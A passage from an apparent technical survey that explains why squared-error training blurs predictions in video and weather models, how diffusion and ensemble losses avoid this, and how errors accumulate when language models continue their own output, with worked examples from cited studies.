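The two-outcome argument appears in Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, who tried two remedies. Their gradient-difference loss compares the brightness steps between neighbouring pixels. Let *s<sub>n</sub>* be the size of the step between the *n*-th pair of neighbours (side by side or one above the other) in the true frame, and *ŝ<sub>n</sub>* the size of the step at the same place in the prediction. The loss is

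$$\sum_{n}\lvert s_n-\hat s_n\rvert^{\alpha}$$

Blurring a predictable edge raises this loss because it replaces one large step in brightness with many small ones. The loss does not solve the left-or-right problem, because it compares edges at the same position and so again counts a misplaced edge twice. The grey frame, the sharp guess and the empty frame have the same average loss when α = 1, and the grey frame has the lowest when α = 2.

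The adversarial loss addresses the problem. As in a GAN, the predictor trains against a second network, the discriminator, which here receives the earlier frames followed by either the real continuation or the predicted one. The discriminator can easily recognise a frame with two grey objects as fake, but not a frame with a single white object on one side or the other. The adversarial loss was unstable on its own, because the predictor could fool the discriminator with frames unlike the true ones, so Mathieu and colleagues kept the squared error and added the adversarial loss at a weight of 0.05.

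They trained on patches of 32 by 32 pixels from Sports1m, a collection of sports videos, and chose patches with enough movement. Each network predicted a fifth frame from four, and then used its prediction to produce a sixth. The test scores come from the moving areas of 378 videos in UCF101, a collection of human actions. Higher is better in every column:

| Method | PSNR, first frame | PSNR, second frame | Sharpness, first frame |
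|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 27.6 | 22.5 | 24.7 |
| Absolute error | 28.7 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| Gradient difference and absolute error | 29.9 | 26.4 | 25.0 |
| Adversarial and squared error | 30.6 | 26.1 | 25.2 |
| Adversarial and gradient difference | 31.5 | 28.0 | 25.4 |
| Copy of the last input frame | 28.6 | 26.3 | 24.6 |
| Moving pixels along their recent paths | 31.6 | 28.2 | 25.3 |

These scores fit the averaging argument poorly, so the case against squared error rests more on the derivation than on this experiment. PSNR is squared error on another scale, so a network that output the conditional mean would have the best PSNR. The squared-error network instead had the worst, below even that of copying the last frame. Something else must have lowered its score, perhaps poor optimisation or the difference between the training and test videos. The comparison is also uneven because the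 gradient-difference and adversarial networks in the table had further training on larger patches, which raised the gradient-difference network's PSNR by 0.5 decibels on the first frame and 1.5 on the second.

In longer rollouts on small patches, the adversarial predictions stayed much sharper than the others. Mathieu and colleagues note that these sharper predictions no longer resembled the true video but still looked realistic.

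### The perception-distortion tradeoff

When the input leaves several outcomes possible, a model must trade accuracy against realism. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved this in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* for image restoration, where a program takes a degraded image *Y* and outputs an estimate *X̂* of the original *X*. Frame prediction has the same form if *Y* is the earlier frames.

They call the average dissimilarity Δ between estimate and original the distortion. Perceptual quality is a separate matter: how far the distribution of the program's outputs is from the distribution of real images, whatever the original looked like. If *d* is the total variation distance, this has a concrete meaning. An ideal observer who sees one image, equally likely to be real or generated, identifies it correctly with probability ½ + *d*/2. The best perceptual quality at distortion *D* is then

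$$P(D)=\min_{p_{\hat X\mid Y}} d\big(p_X,\,p_{\hat X}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(X,\hat X)\big]\le D$$

Their main theorem states that *P*(*D*) never rises as *D* increases, and that it is convex for common choices of *d*. The first part follows almost immediately, because a looser limit on distortion admits more programs. The tradeoff matters because the curve generally starts above zero, which means that the most accurate program does not produce realistic images. Blau and Michaeli show that no measure of distortion reliably avoids this tradeoff. Even if minimising some measure happens to reproduce the distribution of real images, an arbitrarily small change in the data can break the match. The result covers SSIM and distances between neural-network features, such as LPIPS, though in their tests the tradeoff was milder for measures that capture the content of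 an image.

In the left-or-right example, the curve is a straight line. The grey frame has a distortion of 0.25, and the observer recognises it as generated every time. A sharp frame with the side drawn at random has a distortion of 0.5, and the observer can do no better than chance. A program that mixes the two gives *P*(*D*) = 2 − 4*D*. A program that always puts the object on the left also has a distortion of 0.5, but the observer is correct 75% of the time because real objects also appear on the right.

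Blau and Michaeli show that full realism can be achieved with at most twice the minimum squared error. Drawing *X̂* at random from the distribution of real images given *Y* gives exactly twice the minimum, because the original and the estimate then vary independently around the same mean. This doubling is the 3-decibel loss in PSNR that a perfect video model with plain sampling would have.

Other methods can raise the squared error by less, because the definition only requires the outputs to match real images overall. Suppose someone has to estimate a normally distributed number with a standard deviation of 1 from a measurement with equally large noise. Halving the measurement gives the lowest squared error, 0.5, but the estimates have only half the variance of the real numbers. Multiplying the measurement by 0.71 instead restores the variance and raises the error only to 0.59. Such rescaling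 is not enough for a predicted frame, which has to fit the particular frames before it. If the outputs must have the right distribution for every input, the squared error is exactly twice the minimum.

Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold. No program had both the lowest distortion and the best perceptual quality, which they measured with an automatic index. The programs with the most realistic output had nearly √2 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones, close to the factor of two in squared error. Among good programs, those with higher PSNR therefore tended to produce blurrier pictures. Poor programs could improve in both accuracy and perceptual quality at once, which may be why the sharper networks of Mathieu and colleagues also had better PSNR.

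Choosing the single most probable image does not solve the problem either. In another test, Blau and Michaeli restored noisy images from a set of 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blank squares. The blank square had a probability of 1 in 11, and each digit image 1 in 59,400. As the noise increased, the most probable restoration was blank more often, much like the empty outputs of translation models. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) still measures perceptual quality by a divergence between distributions. It also covers the extension to compression, where the number of available bits is traded off against distortion and perceptual quality.

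### Whether likelihood is to blame

Blur comes from modelling the frame with a single Gaussian, not from maximum likelihood itself. Minimising squared error is maximum likelihood for a Gaussian with fixed variance, and a single Gaussian cannot represent two separate outcomes. A model that can represent both achieves a much higher likelihood. For one pixel on each side, the best Gaussian centred on grey with independent pixel noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a loss of 1.45 nats. An equal mixture of two Gaussians centred on the sharp frames, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, produces sharp samples and has a loss of −3.46 nats, which is 4.9 nats lower. Losses can be negative for continuous quantities because densities can exceed one.

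The mixture model first samples a latent variable, which selects one Gaussian, and then draws the pixels from that Gaussian. Each Gaussian still has a squared-error loss, but it only has to fit one outcome, so its mean doesn't blend several.

Discrete tokens are another solution. A model that outputs a probability for each token can give one half to "white" and one half to "black" without ever producing grey. But it has to draw the tokens in sequence, each conditioned on the earlier ones. If it draws the two sides independently, a quarter of its frames contain two objects and another quarter contain none. Conditioning the right side on the left prevents both errors and, here too, improves the likelihood, lowering the loss from 1.39 nats to 0.69.

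Wu and colleagues' video model converts frames into tokens and learns them by maximum likelihood, and the failure they report is repetition. Even with discrete prediction, later processing can blur the frames. Mathieu and colleagues describe a network by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and others that predicted image patches from a fixed set, as a language model predicts words. Its frames were blurred because the developers averaged 64 predictions from shifted grids to hide the borders between patches.

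The blur also depends on which output developers show. They usually show the mean, which looks smooth, because a sample from the single Gaussian would be grey with random noise in every pixel. The likelihood objective still contributes to the blur because it favours covering every outcome, a preference Huszár criticised. A single Gaussian cannot fit each possible outcome separately, so it has to compromise between them, and maximising likelihood makes the prediction their average.

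### Why diffusion models do not blur

Diffusion models also train with squared error, and each of their predictions is a conditional mean. They still produce sharp images because they generate each image in many small steps, and each prediction depends on the output of the earlier steps.

Describe the example by a single number *x*, the brightness on the right minus the brightness on the left. It is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and 0 is the grey frame. The training procedure adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to *x* and asks the network to recover *x* from the result *y*. By Bayes' rule, the prediction with the lowest squared error is

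$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]=\tanh\big(y/\sigma^2\big)$$

With heavy noise this is close to 0, because *y* gives little information about the side. With light noise it is close to 1 or −1. A simple sampler starts from pure noise and moves from a noise level σ to a slightly lower level σ′ by

$$y'=m+\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}(y-m)$$

where *m* is the network's current prediction. The table follows one run with a perfect network and very small steps:

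| Noise level σ | State *y* | Prediction *m* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.998 |

The first prediction is almost exactly the grey average, but the sampler moves only a little way towards it, so the state keeps a slight lean to the right. The next prediction takes that lean into account, and later predictions move further right until the run ends on that side. A run that starts at −5 ends on the left, so random starting noise produces each side half of the time. With the same network, a sampler that went from σ = 10 to zero in a single step would output 0.05, which is a blurred frame.

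Diffusion is thus another latent-variable model, with the noisier versions of the image as its latent variables. The Gaussian assumption does little harm here because, given an image with slightly more noise, the possible images with slightly less noise form one round cloud, even if the possible finished images do not.

### Smoothed weather forecasts

Blur from squared error is a practical problem in weather forecasting. GraphCast, a neural network, predicts global weather six hours ahead and takes its own predictions as input to forecast further. Its forecasts are accurate by the usual scores but too smooth. Meteorologists call the cause a "double penalty" because a storm forecast in the wrong place counts as both a missed storm and a false one.

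Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive how much smoothing squared error rewards. Let the true anomaly have a variance of 1, and let the forecast have standard deviation *s* and correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

$$s^2+1-2s\rho$$

which is smallest at *s* = ρ. With a correlation of 0.4, a forecast at full strength has an error of 1.2, and a forecast of no anomaly at all has 1.0. Shrinking the forecast to 40% of its natural strength gives 0.84.

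The same argument holds separately for features of every size, from continental pressure systems to small storms, because squared error is a sum over spatial scales. Small features are the hardest to predict, so they lose the most strength. Subich and colleagues found that during the training of a coarse version of GraphCast, the strength of features about 400 kilometres across closely followed their correlation with the truth. Once the training covered forecasts of up to three days, smoothing increased with forecast length. The standard GraphCast has grid points about 28 kilometres apart, but its five-day forecasts lost a quarter of the energy at a scale of about 1,250 kilometres.

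Their remedy changes one factor in the loss. Let *a<sub>k</sub>* and *b<sub>k</sub>* be the strength of forecast and truth at scale *k*, and *c<sub>k</sub>* the correlation between them. Ordinary squared error is

$$\sum_k (a_k-b_k)^2+2a_kb_k(1-c_k)$$

so a model can reduce the penalty for poor correlation by making *a<sub>k</sub>* smaller. Subich and colleagues replace *a<sub>k</sub>b<sub>k</sub>* with the larger of *a<sub>k</sub>*² and *b<sub>k</sub>*², and weakening the forecast then no longer helps. Fine-tuning GraphCast on this loss took 26 GPU-days, compared with about a GPU-year for training similar models from scratch.

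The smoothing nearly disappeared. Subich and colleagues put the new effective resolution at 160 kilometres, but this isn't directly comparable with the earlier 1,250 kilometres, because the old limit is the scale at which the forecast has too little energy and the new one is the scale at which it begins to have too much. The same extra training with ordinary squared error left the forecasts smooth, so the improvement came from the new loss. For tropical cyclones in the summer of 2022, both versions predicted position equally well, but the original made the storms too weak, increasingly so in longer forecasts. The new version kept them about as strong as in the analyses from which the forecasts start. It forecast precipitation slightly worse at short range, probably because rain is local and never negative, so its strength at each scale does not behave like Gaussian noise.

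In an appendix, Subich and colleagues replace squared error with a likelihood-based loss, a KL divergence that counts the unpredictable part of the forecast as uncertainty. They find that the best forecast strength under this loss never falls below about 0.66 of the true strength, whereas under squared error it falls to zero as the correlation between forecast and truth does. Their formula appears to lack a factor of one half before the logarithm. With that factor the minimum is 0.87, so the KL loss would weaken the forecast even less than they report.

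A sharp single forecast is still only one guess. Other developers train models to produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that should vary as much as the weather could. GenCast does this with diffusion and a squared-error loss. Several other models use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for two independent ensemble members *X* and *X*′ and an observation *y* is

$$\mathbb{E}\lvert X-y\rvert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lvert X-X'\rvert$$

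The first term rewards closeness to the observation and the second rewards spread. At one place in the left-or-right example, an ensemble that always predicts grey scores 0.5, while one that draws black or white at random scores 0.25. Lower is better, so the incentive to blur is gone. Anyone who wants the lowest squared error can still average the ensemble's members afterwards.

Subich and colleagues also used this score, which does not reward blur, on makeshift ensembles of nine GraphCast forecasts started twelve hours apart. At five days, their loss, which produces sharper forecasts, did best for temperature and for the height of pressure surfaces, but fine-tuning with absolute error did better for humidity and wind.

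CRPS computed at single points doesn't measure whether the values at different points fit together. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) illustrates this by shuffling the members of a perfect ensemble separately at each location, which leaves the score unchanged but makes every map implausible. In the small example, half of the shuffled frames would contain two objects or none, just as with independently drawn tokens. An energy score treats the whole map as one vector, so shuffling worsens it. If the distance between the two sharp frames is 1, the energy score is 0.25 for the true ensemble and 0.30 for the shuffled one.

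Another way to close the gap is to score how much variation a forecast has at each spatial scale. *FourCastNet 3* and *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) both add a term that does this. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that such a term brought the distribution of energy across scales closer to reality.

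Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) make the most direct comparison so far in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*. They trained one model design, at about one-degree resolution, separately on pointwise CRPS, a global energy score and an energy score over small neighbourhoods. Forecast skill was broadly similar, though in the tropics the neighbourhood version did somewhat better and the global version somewhat worse. In a second set of twelve training runs, every way of making the loss sensitive to spatial scale produced more realistic maps. They describe the study as preliminary and suspect that the largest differences came from how heavily each loss weighted each scale.

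## How errors grow when a model continues its own output

A weather model that forecasts ten days ahead takes its own predictions as input, and so does a language model that writes a page. Suppose a language model is adding up a column of figures in writing and puts down 57 where the running total is 75. It then predicts the rest of the text from a history that includes the wrong total. Because of exposure bias, the model was not trained on such histories. It may continue correctly from 57, or the unfamiliar history may lead it to make another mistake, which makes the history even less like the training data. The harm from exposure bias depends on whether the model can recover from a mistake and whether it could have fitted the data in the first place.

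### What a constant error rate implies

If each step has an error with probability ε, an output of *T* steps is error-free with probability (1 − ε)<sup>*T*</sup>. At an error rate of 1%, 37% of 100-step outputs are error-free, but only 0.004% of 1,000-step outputs are. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, used a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" to make a similar argument in a 2023 debate.

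Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round and ask how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to *s*:

$$T_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\approx\frac{-\ln s}{\varepsilon}$$

A model with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, and cutting the rate to 0.1% extends that to 693 steps. The improvement adds only 0.9 percentage points to accuracy on a single-step test, but it makes the longest task the model can complete at those odds ten times as long.

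The estimate assumes that steps fail independently, that the error rate never changes, and that nothing repairs an error. It also treats every departure from one right answer as fatal, which is more reasonable for arithmetic than for an essay. The estimate doesn't depend on exposure bias, since a student who answers 100 unrelated questions, with a 1% risk of error on each, has the same 37% chance of a perfect paper. Exposure bias would raise the error rate after the first mistake, and recovery would limit the damage, but the estimate includes neither.

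### The worst case and the repairable case

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) show that teacher forcing is a form of behaviour cloning, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Results about behaviour cloning, including a bound that Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010, therefore also apply to text generation.

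Let each step of a run cost between 0 and 1, and suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Let ε<sub>*t*</sub> be the probability that the clone departs from the expert at step *t* in situations that the expert reaches, and let ε be the average over the *T* steps. Until its first mistake, the clone only meets situations from the expert's own runs, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step *t* is at most ε<sub>*t*</sub>. In the worst case, that step and all later ones then cost 1 more than they would have cost the expert. The expected excess cost is therefore at most

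$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the bound is an average of 10 lost steps per run. The clone reaches this bound if it makes all its errors on the first step, because one run in ten then loses all 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the worst case is an average of 5.05 lost steps per run, which still roughly quadruples when the run is twice as long.

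Now suppose a mistake affects only one step, after which the clone returns to familiar situations and its usual error rate. The excess cost is then about *T*ε, or 0.1. This is a hundred times lower than before, with the same error rate on recorded data, only because the clone recovers after a mistake.

Whether a mistake is repairable depends on the task, but the clone must also know how to repair it. A skilled driver can steer a car back from the edge of the road, yet recordings of skilled drivers may never show a car there. DAgger, a method that Ross and colleagues published in 2011, supplies the missing lessons. The clone drives, the expert states the right action in each situation that the clone gets into, and the clone trains on these corrections before driving again. Let μ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The excess cost is then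 at most

$$\mu\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(\text{the clone errs at step } t \text{ of its own run})$$

With an error rate of 0.001 on the clone's own runs and μ = 1, the bound is again 0.1. If a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, as at the edge of a cliff, μ is 100 and the bound is 10 again.

### When likelihood training avoids quadratic growth

The same average error rate can lead to different losses, depending on how mistakes cluster. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the clone might make a single mistake in each of 10% of the expert's runs. Up to 10% of its own runs then go wrong, and the loss can be near 10. If it instead makes 100 mistakes in each of 0.1% of the expert's runs, only 0.1% of its own runs go wrong and the loss is at most 0.1.

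*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) therefore counts runs that contain a disagreement instead of individual steps. A clone and an expert who start in the same place meet the same situations until they first disagree. So the probability that they disagree anywhere in a run is the same whether the clone or the expert chooses the actions, and recordings of the expert are enough to estimate it. Maximum-likelihood training keeps this probability small because it fits the distribution of whole runs. For example, if a candidate clone always contradicts the expert at some point in 10% of runs, the chance that 100 recordings contain no contradiction is less than 0.003%, however long the recordings are.

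If training selects from a finite set Π of candidates and has *n* recorded runs, the excess cost is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *R* is the largest possible total for a run. Length enters only through *R*. If every step can cost 1, then *R* = *T* and the loss grows in proportion to length. If a whole output gets one score between 0 and 1, such as right or wrong, the loss does not grow with length at all.

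The result has three conditions. The candidates must include the expert, and the model must use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. With separate parameters for each step, ln |Π| grows with *T* and the quadratic growth returns. The expert must also be deterministic, which human writers are not. With an expert who acts at random, the worst-case loss is of the order of

$$T\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}}$$

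so the number of recordings needed for a fixed loss again grows with the square of the length. A single score for the whole output still removes the dependence on length. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can improve on these rates in general, including methods like DAgger that consult the expert during training.

Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider agree with the theory. As the runs became longer, the clone's loss relative to the expert stayed the same or fell slightly. In simplified tests with language generation, performance also depended little on length, though the results were less clear.

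### When the model cannot fit the data

A language model of limited size probably cannot reproduce the distribution of all text, so Foster and colleagues' first condition is the most doubtful. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examine what happens without it. They measure fit by the squared Hellinger distance between distributions of whole sequences,

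$$D^2(p,q)=\sum_x\left(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2$$

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never overlap. They show that likelihood training can select a model whose distance is larger than that of the best available model by a factor that grows in proportion to length.

Suppose, for example, that 99% of documents consist of 100 correct tokens, while in the other 1% each token has a 50% chance of being wrong. The model can only give every token the same error rate, independently of the others. Likelihood training sets this rate to the average in the data, 0.5%, so only 61% of the model's documents are free of errors, compared with 99% of the real ones. An error rate of one in 100,000 would make 99.9% of its documents error-free and reduce its squared distance from the data from about 0.45 to 0.01. Likelihood training doesn't choose this lower rate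 because it would give corrupted documents almost no probability, which forward KL penalizes most.

When documents are 1,000 tokens long, fewer than 1% of the selected model's documents are clean, compared with 99% of the better model's. No token in this example depends on an earlier one, so the share of documents with errors can grow with length even without feedback from the model's own output.

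Rohatgi and colleagues examine whether a better objective could prevent this. The data contain enough information, since a known statistical estimator stays within a constant factor of the best model at any length, but optimising it is impractical. With any objective that sums a separate loss for each token, including those used in DAgger and similar methods, the factor can grow at least in proportion to length. For a simple class of models with fixed features, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can remove nearly all of the growth. With a vocabulary of two tokens, extra computation can divide the factor by any fixed number.

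So a restrictive model and a token-by-token objective can together cause errors to grow, and replacing the logarithm with another per-token loss will not remove the problem in general. But these are worst-case results, and they do not show how much error accumulates in ordinary text.

### Measurements on GPT-2

Arora and colleagues tried to measure this with the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They gave it 20,000 openings of 50 tokens from Wikipedia articles and let it continue each text up to a length of 512. Since nobody knows the true distribution of text, they used a copy of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia as the expert. The error at each step is the KL divergence from the expert's next-token distribution to the model's. They compared the total error on the model's own continuations with the total it would have made if its error rate were the same as on human text:

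| Decoding rule | Excess error | Repeated four-word runs |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 5 | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy | 61% | 90% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.94 | 49% | 22% |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Top-*k*, *k* = 100 | 35% | 17% |
| Temperature of 1.2 | 25% | 16% |

Human text had 3% repeated runs. The total error grew almost quadratically with length, which Arora and colleagues see as confirmation of the theory. But the total was at most 1.7 times the minimum, whereas it would have been hundreds of times the minimum if the bound of *T*²ε held with equality. GPT-2 did worse on its own text than on human text, but it stayed far closer to the case where errors can be repaired than to the worst case.

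Perplexity did not reflect how errors accumulated. Its logarithm correlated almost perfectly with the error on human text (0.9997) but only weakly with the error per token on generated text (0.40). This is expected because perplexity is computed only on human text, where the model never continues its own output.

The measurement is limited because its expert model had no more training on unusual histories than GPT-2 did. Where both models predict equally poorly, their predictions may agree, and the measured error will be small. This could explain why sampling at a temperature of 1.2, which produces more improbable tokens than plain sampling, had the lowest excess error. Arora and colleagues also infer that accumulated error causes repetitive text, because the decoding rules with more excess error mostly produce more repetition. But repetition could instead cause the excess error, since loops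 reinforce themselves once they begin and create histories that human writers rarely produce.

Tianxing He and colleagues concluded in 2019 that language models can recover from their own errors well enough to offset exposure bias. This conflicts more with Arora and colleagues' conclusion than with their figures, because one would expect excess errors of 25% to 70% over hundreds of tokens from a model that recovers often but incompletely.

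### How earlier mistakes lead to later ones

Sinha and colleagues built a task that has one right answer at every step and needs no expert model. The model gets a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and states the new total. They count a turn as correct if the model updated its own previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one mistake does not automatically make the following turns wrong.

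The tests used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about a 50% chance of getting through 69. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task needed no knowledge beyond the dictionary. The models made almost no errors when they looked up numbers or added pairs of numbers as separate tasks, so the difficulty was mainly in keeping the total up to date.

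Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length alone reduced it, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so length had little effect on them, but they still got worse when the history contained errors.

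This experiment is better evidence than a comparison of decoding rules because it changes only the errors in the history. However, it does not show that the models lacked training on faulty histories, because a perfect model of the data could behave the same way. Suppose 90% of writers make mistakes in 1% of their steps and the other 10% in half of them. The average error rate at the first step is 5.9%. After a mistake at that step, the writer is probably careless, and Bayes' rule gives an error rate of 43% at the next step. After ten correct steps, it gives 1%. A model that predicts what comes next in a document should therefore assign a higher probability to mistakes after a mistake. Sinha and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the model continues its context in the most likely way, and larger models are better at this.

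If so, part of the problem comes from the likelihood objective and would remain even with unlimited data and an ideal network. A perfect model would make no more mistakes overall than the writers did, but a user who wants correct sums does not want the model to imitate a careless writer.

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before each answer, however, were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the history contained no errors or only errors. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Or the models may work out each turn afresh, since the software removes their earlier reasoning from the history and their new reasoning rarely refers to earlier answers. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier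 errors, which supports the first explanation. Showing an ordinary model only the last few turns reduced the effect, which supports the second. Asking models to check their earlier totals helped little, because they used up their context or made mistakes while checking.

In a further test, the models received many words in a single turn and had to state only the final total. Without written reasoning, none of the models could handle more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, managed over 100, and the strongest commercial models at the time managed the following numbers with at least 80% accuracy. The last column converts them into an error rate per step, assuming that the rate was constant:

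| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All of these models would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps. GPT-5's chain of thought over 2,000 additions is also its own output, so its result shows that a model can continue from a very long stretch of its own output without failing.

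The task is artificial, and a few lines of code would solve it. To see whether the effect occurs elsewhere, Sinha and colleagues read published records of failed attempts by AI agents. They judged that a similar effect contributed to about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). These are rough estimates, because it is often unclear which step was the mistake.

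### When teacher forcing fails to teach a plan

All these arguments about accumulation assume a model that usually predicts the next token correctly when the preceding tokens are correct. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a different failure, in which teacher forcing never produces such a model.

Their task is a simpler form of the star-graph task from the experiments on loops. The start node is the centre, and the training paths lead straight to the goal. The task is easy to solve backwards because only one edge leads into each node. A program can follow these edges from the goal to the centre and then write the path in reverse.

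Teacher forcing makes a shortcut possible. The model can predict the fourth node of a training path by finding the edge that starts at the recorded third node and copying the node at its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. The shortcut works for every node except the first one after the start, where several edges lead outwards.

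The shortcut also makes it harder to learn to predict that first node. If the model had to predict the whole path without seeing any of it, the node before the goal would require one backward step, the node before that two, and so on. Learning the easier predictions could prepare the model for the harder ones. With teacher forcing, the shortcut already predicts all of these nodes, so only the first node trains the model to work backwards, and predicting it requires the whole chain of steps at once.

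Trained models therefore pick the first node at random and then follow that path without a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan found this with transformers and with Mamba, a different kind of network, on new graphs like those in training. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a fine-tuned GPT-2, a smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch and Mamba all stayed at chance even with only two paths. Pipis and colleagues attribute this failure, like the one in their own experiments, to optimisation rather than to the size of the networks.

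Unlike accumulating errors, this failure does not get worse with longer outputs, because the only mistake comes at the first step. With five paths of four edges, the model predicts 80% of the tokens correctly when given the correct history, and 20% of its complete paths reach the goal. With paths of 40 edges, it predicts 98% of the tokens correctly, but still only 20% of its complete paths reach the goal. The two problems can also occur together. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how a wrong first choice during generation can lead to a series of further errors.

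They also need different remedies. If a model is right at nearly every step, software can check its work, go back to the last correct step and try again. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no such procedure can extract a plan from a model that has not learnt one. In this small task, it could still find the answer by trial and error, since 20 random attempts at five paths include the right one 99% of the time. But a problem with ten such choices in a row would have almost ten million combinations.

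Bachmann and Nagarajan tried removing the shortcut with "teacherless" training, in which the network has to predict all the tokens of the answer without seeing any of them. This solved the task in some settings, which supports their explanation, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* notes that it did not work consistently. Since the network can learn the same data under one form of training and not under another, the failure comes from the way it learns from the likelihood objective. Predicting the correct path is still optimal under that objective, because picking the right first node would lower the loss.

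### Scheduled sampling

An early attempt to remove exposure bias was scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015. It mixes the model's own tokens into the training histories. At each position of a recorded sentence, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the usual loss for the recorded token, given the history so far.
2. With probability κ, it adds the recorded token to the history.
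3. Otherwise, it draws a token from the model and adds that instead.

Training starts with κ = 1, which is ordinary teacher forcing, and lowers it gradually towards 0.

Huszár showed that this procedure is inconsistent. Even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, it does not recover the data distribution. His proof uses sequences of two symbols. If the algorithm replaces the first symbol with a draw *z* from the model, it still trains the model to predict the second symbol of the original sequence, which has nothing to do with *z*. The objective is therefore

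$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_1),q(x_1)\big)+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_2\mid z),q(x_2\mid z)\big)+(1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_2),q(x_2\mid z)\big)$$

The middle term asks for the right second symbol after *z*, while the last asks for the overall frequencies of second symbols, whatever *z* is. If the model already has the right distribution for the first symbol, the best compromise is

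$$q(x_2\mid z)=\kappa\,p(x_2\mid z)+(1-\kappa)\,p(x_2)$$

Suppose the data contain only "New York" and "Los Angeles", equally often. When the algorithm replaces "New" with "Los", it trains the model to write "York" after "Los". With κ = 0.5, the optimal model produces "Los York" or "New Angeles" a quarter of the time, and as κ approaches 0 it does so half of the time. In that limit, the model would recover from mistakes, because its predictions depend only on the position in the sequence and not on the earlier words.

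Scheduled sampling nevertheless contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition. Huszár suggests that training may have stopped well before it reached the faulty optimum. His proof covers the version that draws tokens at random. He found it harder to analyse a variant that inserts the most probable token.

DAgger avoids the contradiction because the expert responds to the history the model produced, and so would answer "Angeles" after "Los". For text, this requires an expert who can continue any half-finished passage. People are too slow and expensive for this at scale, but developers can use a large model as the expert when they train a smaller one.

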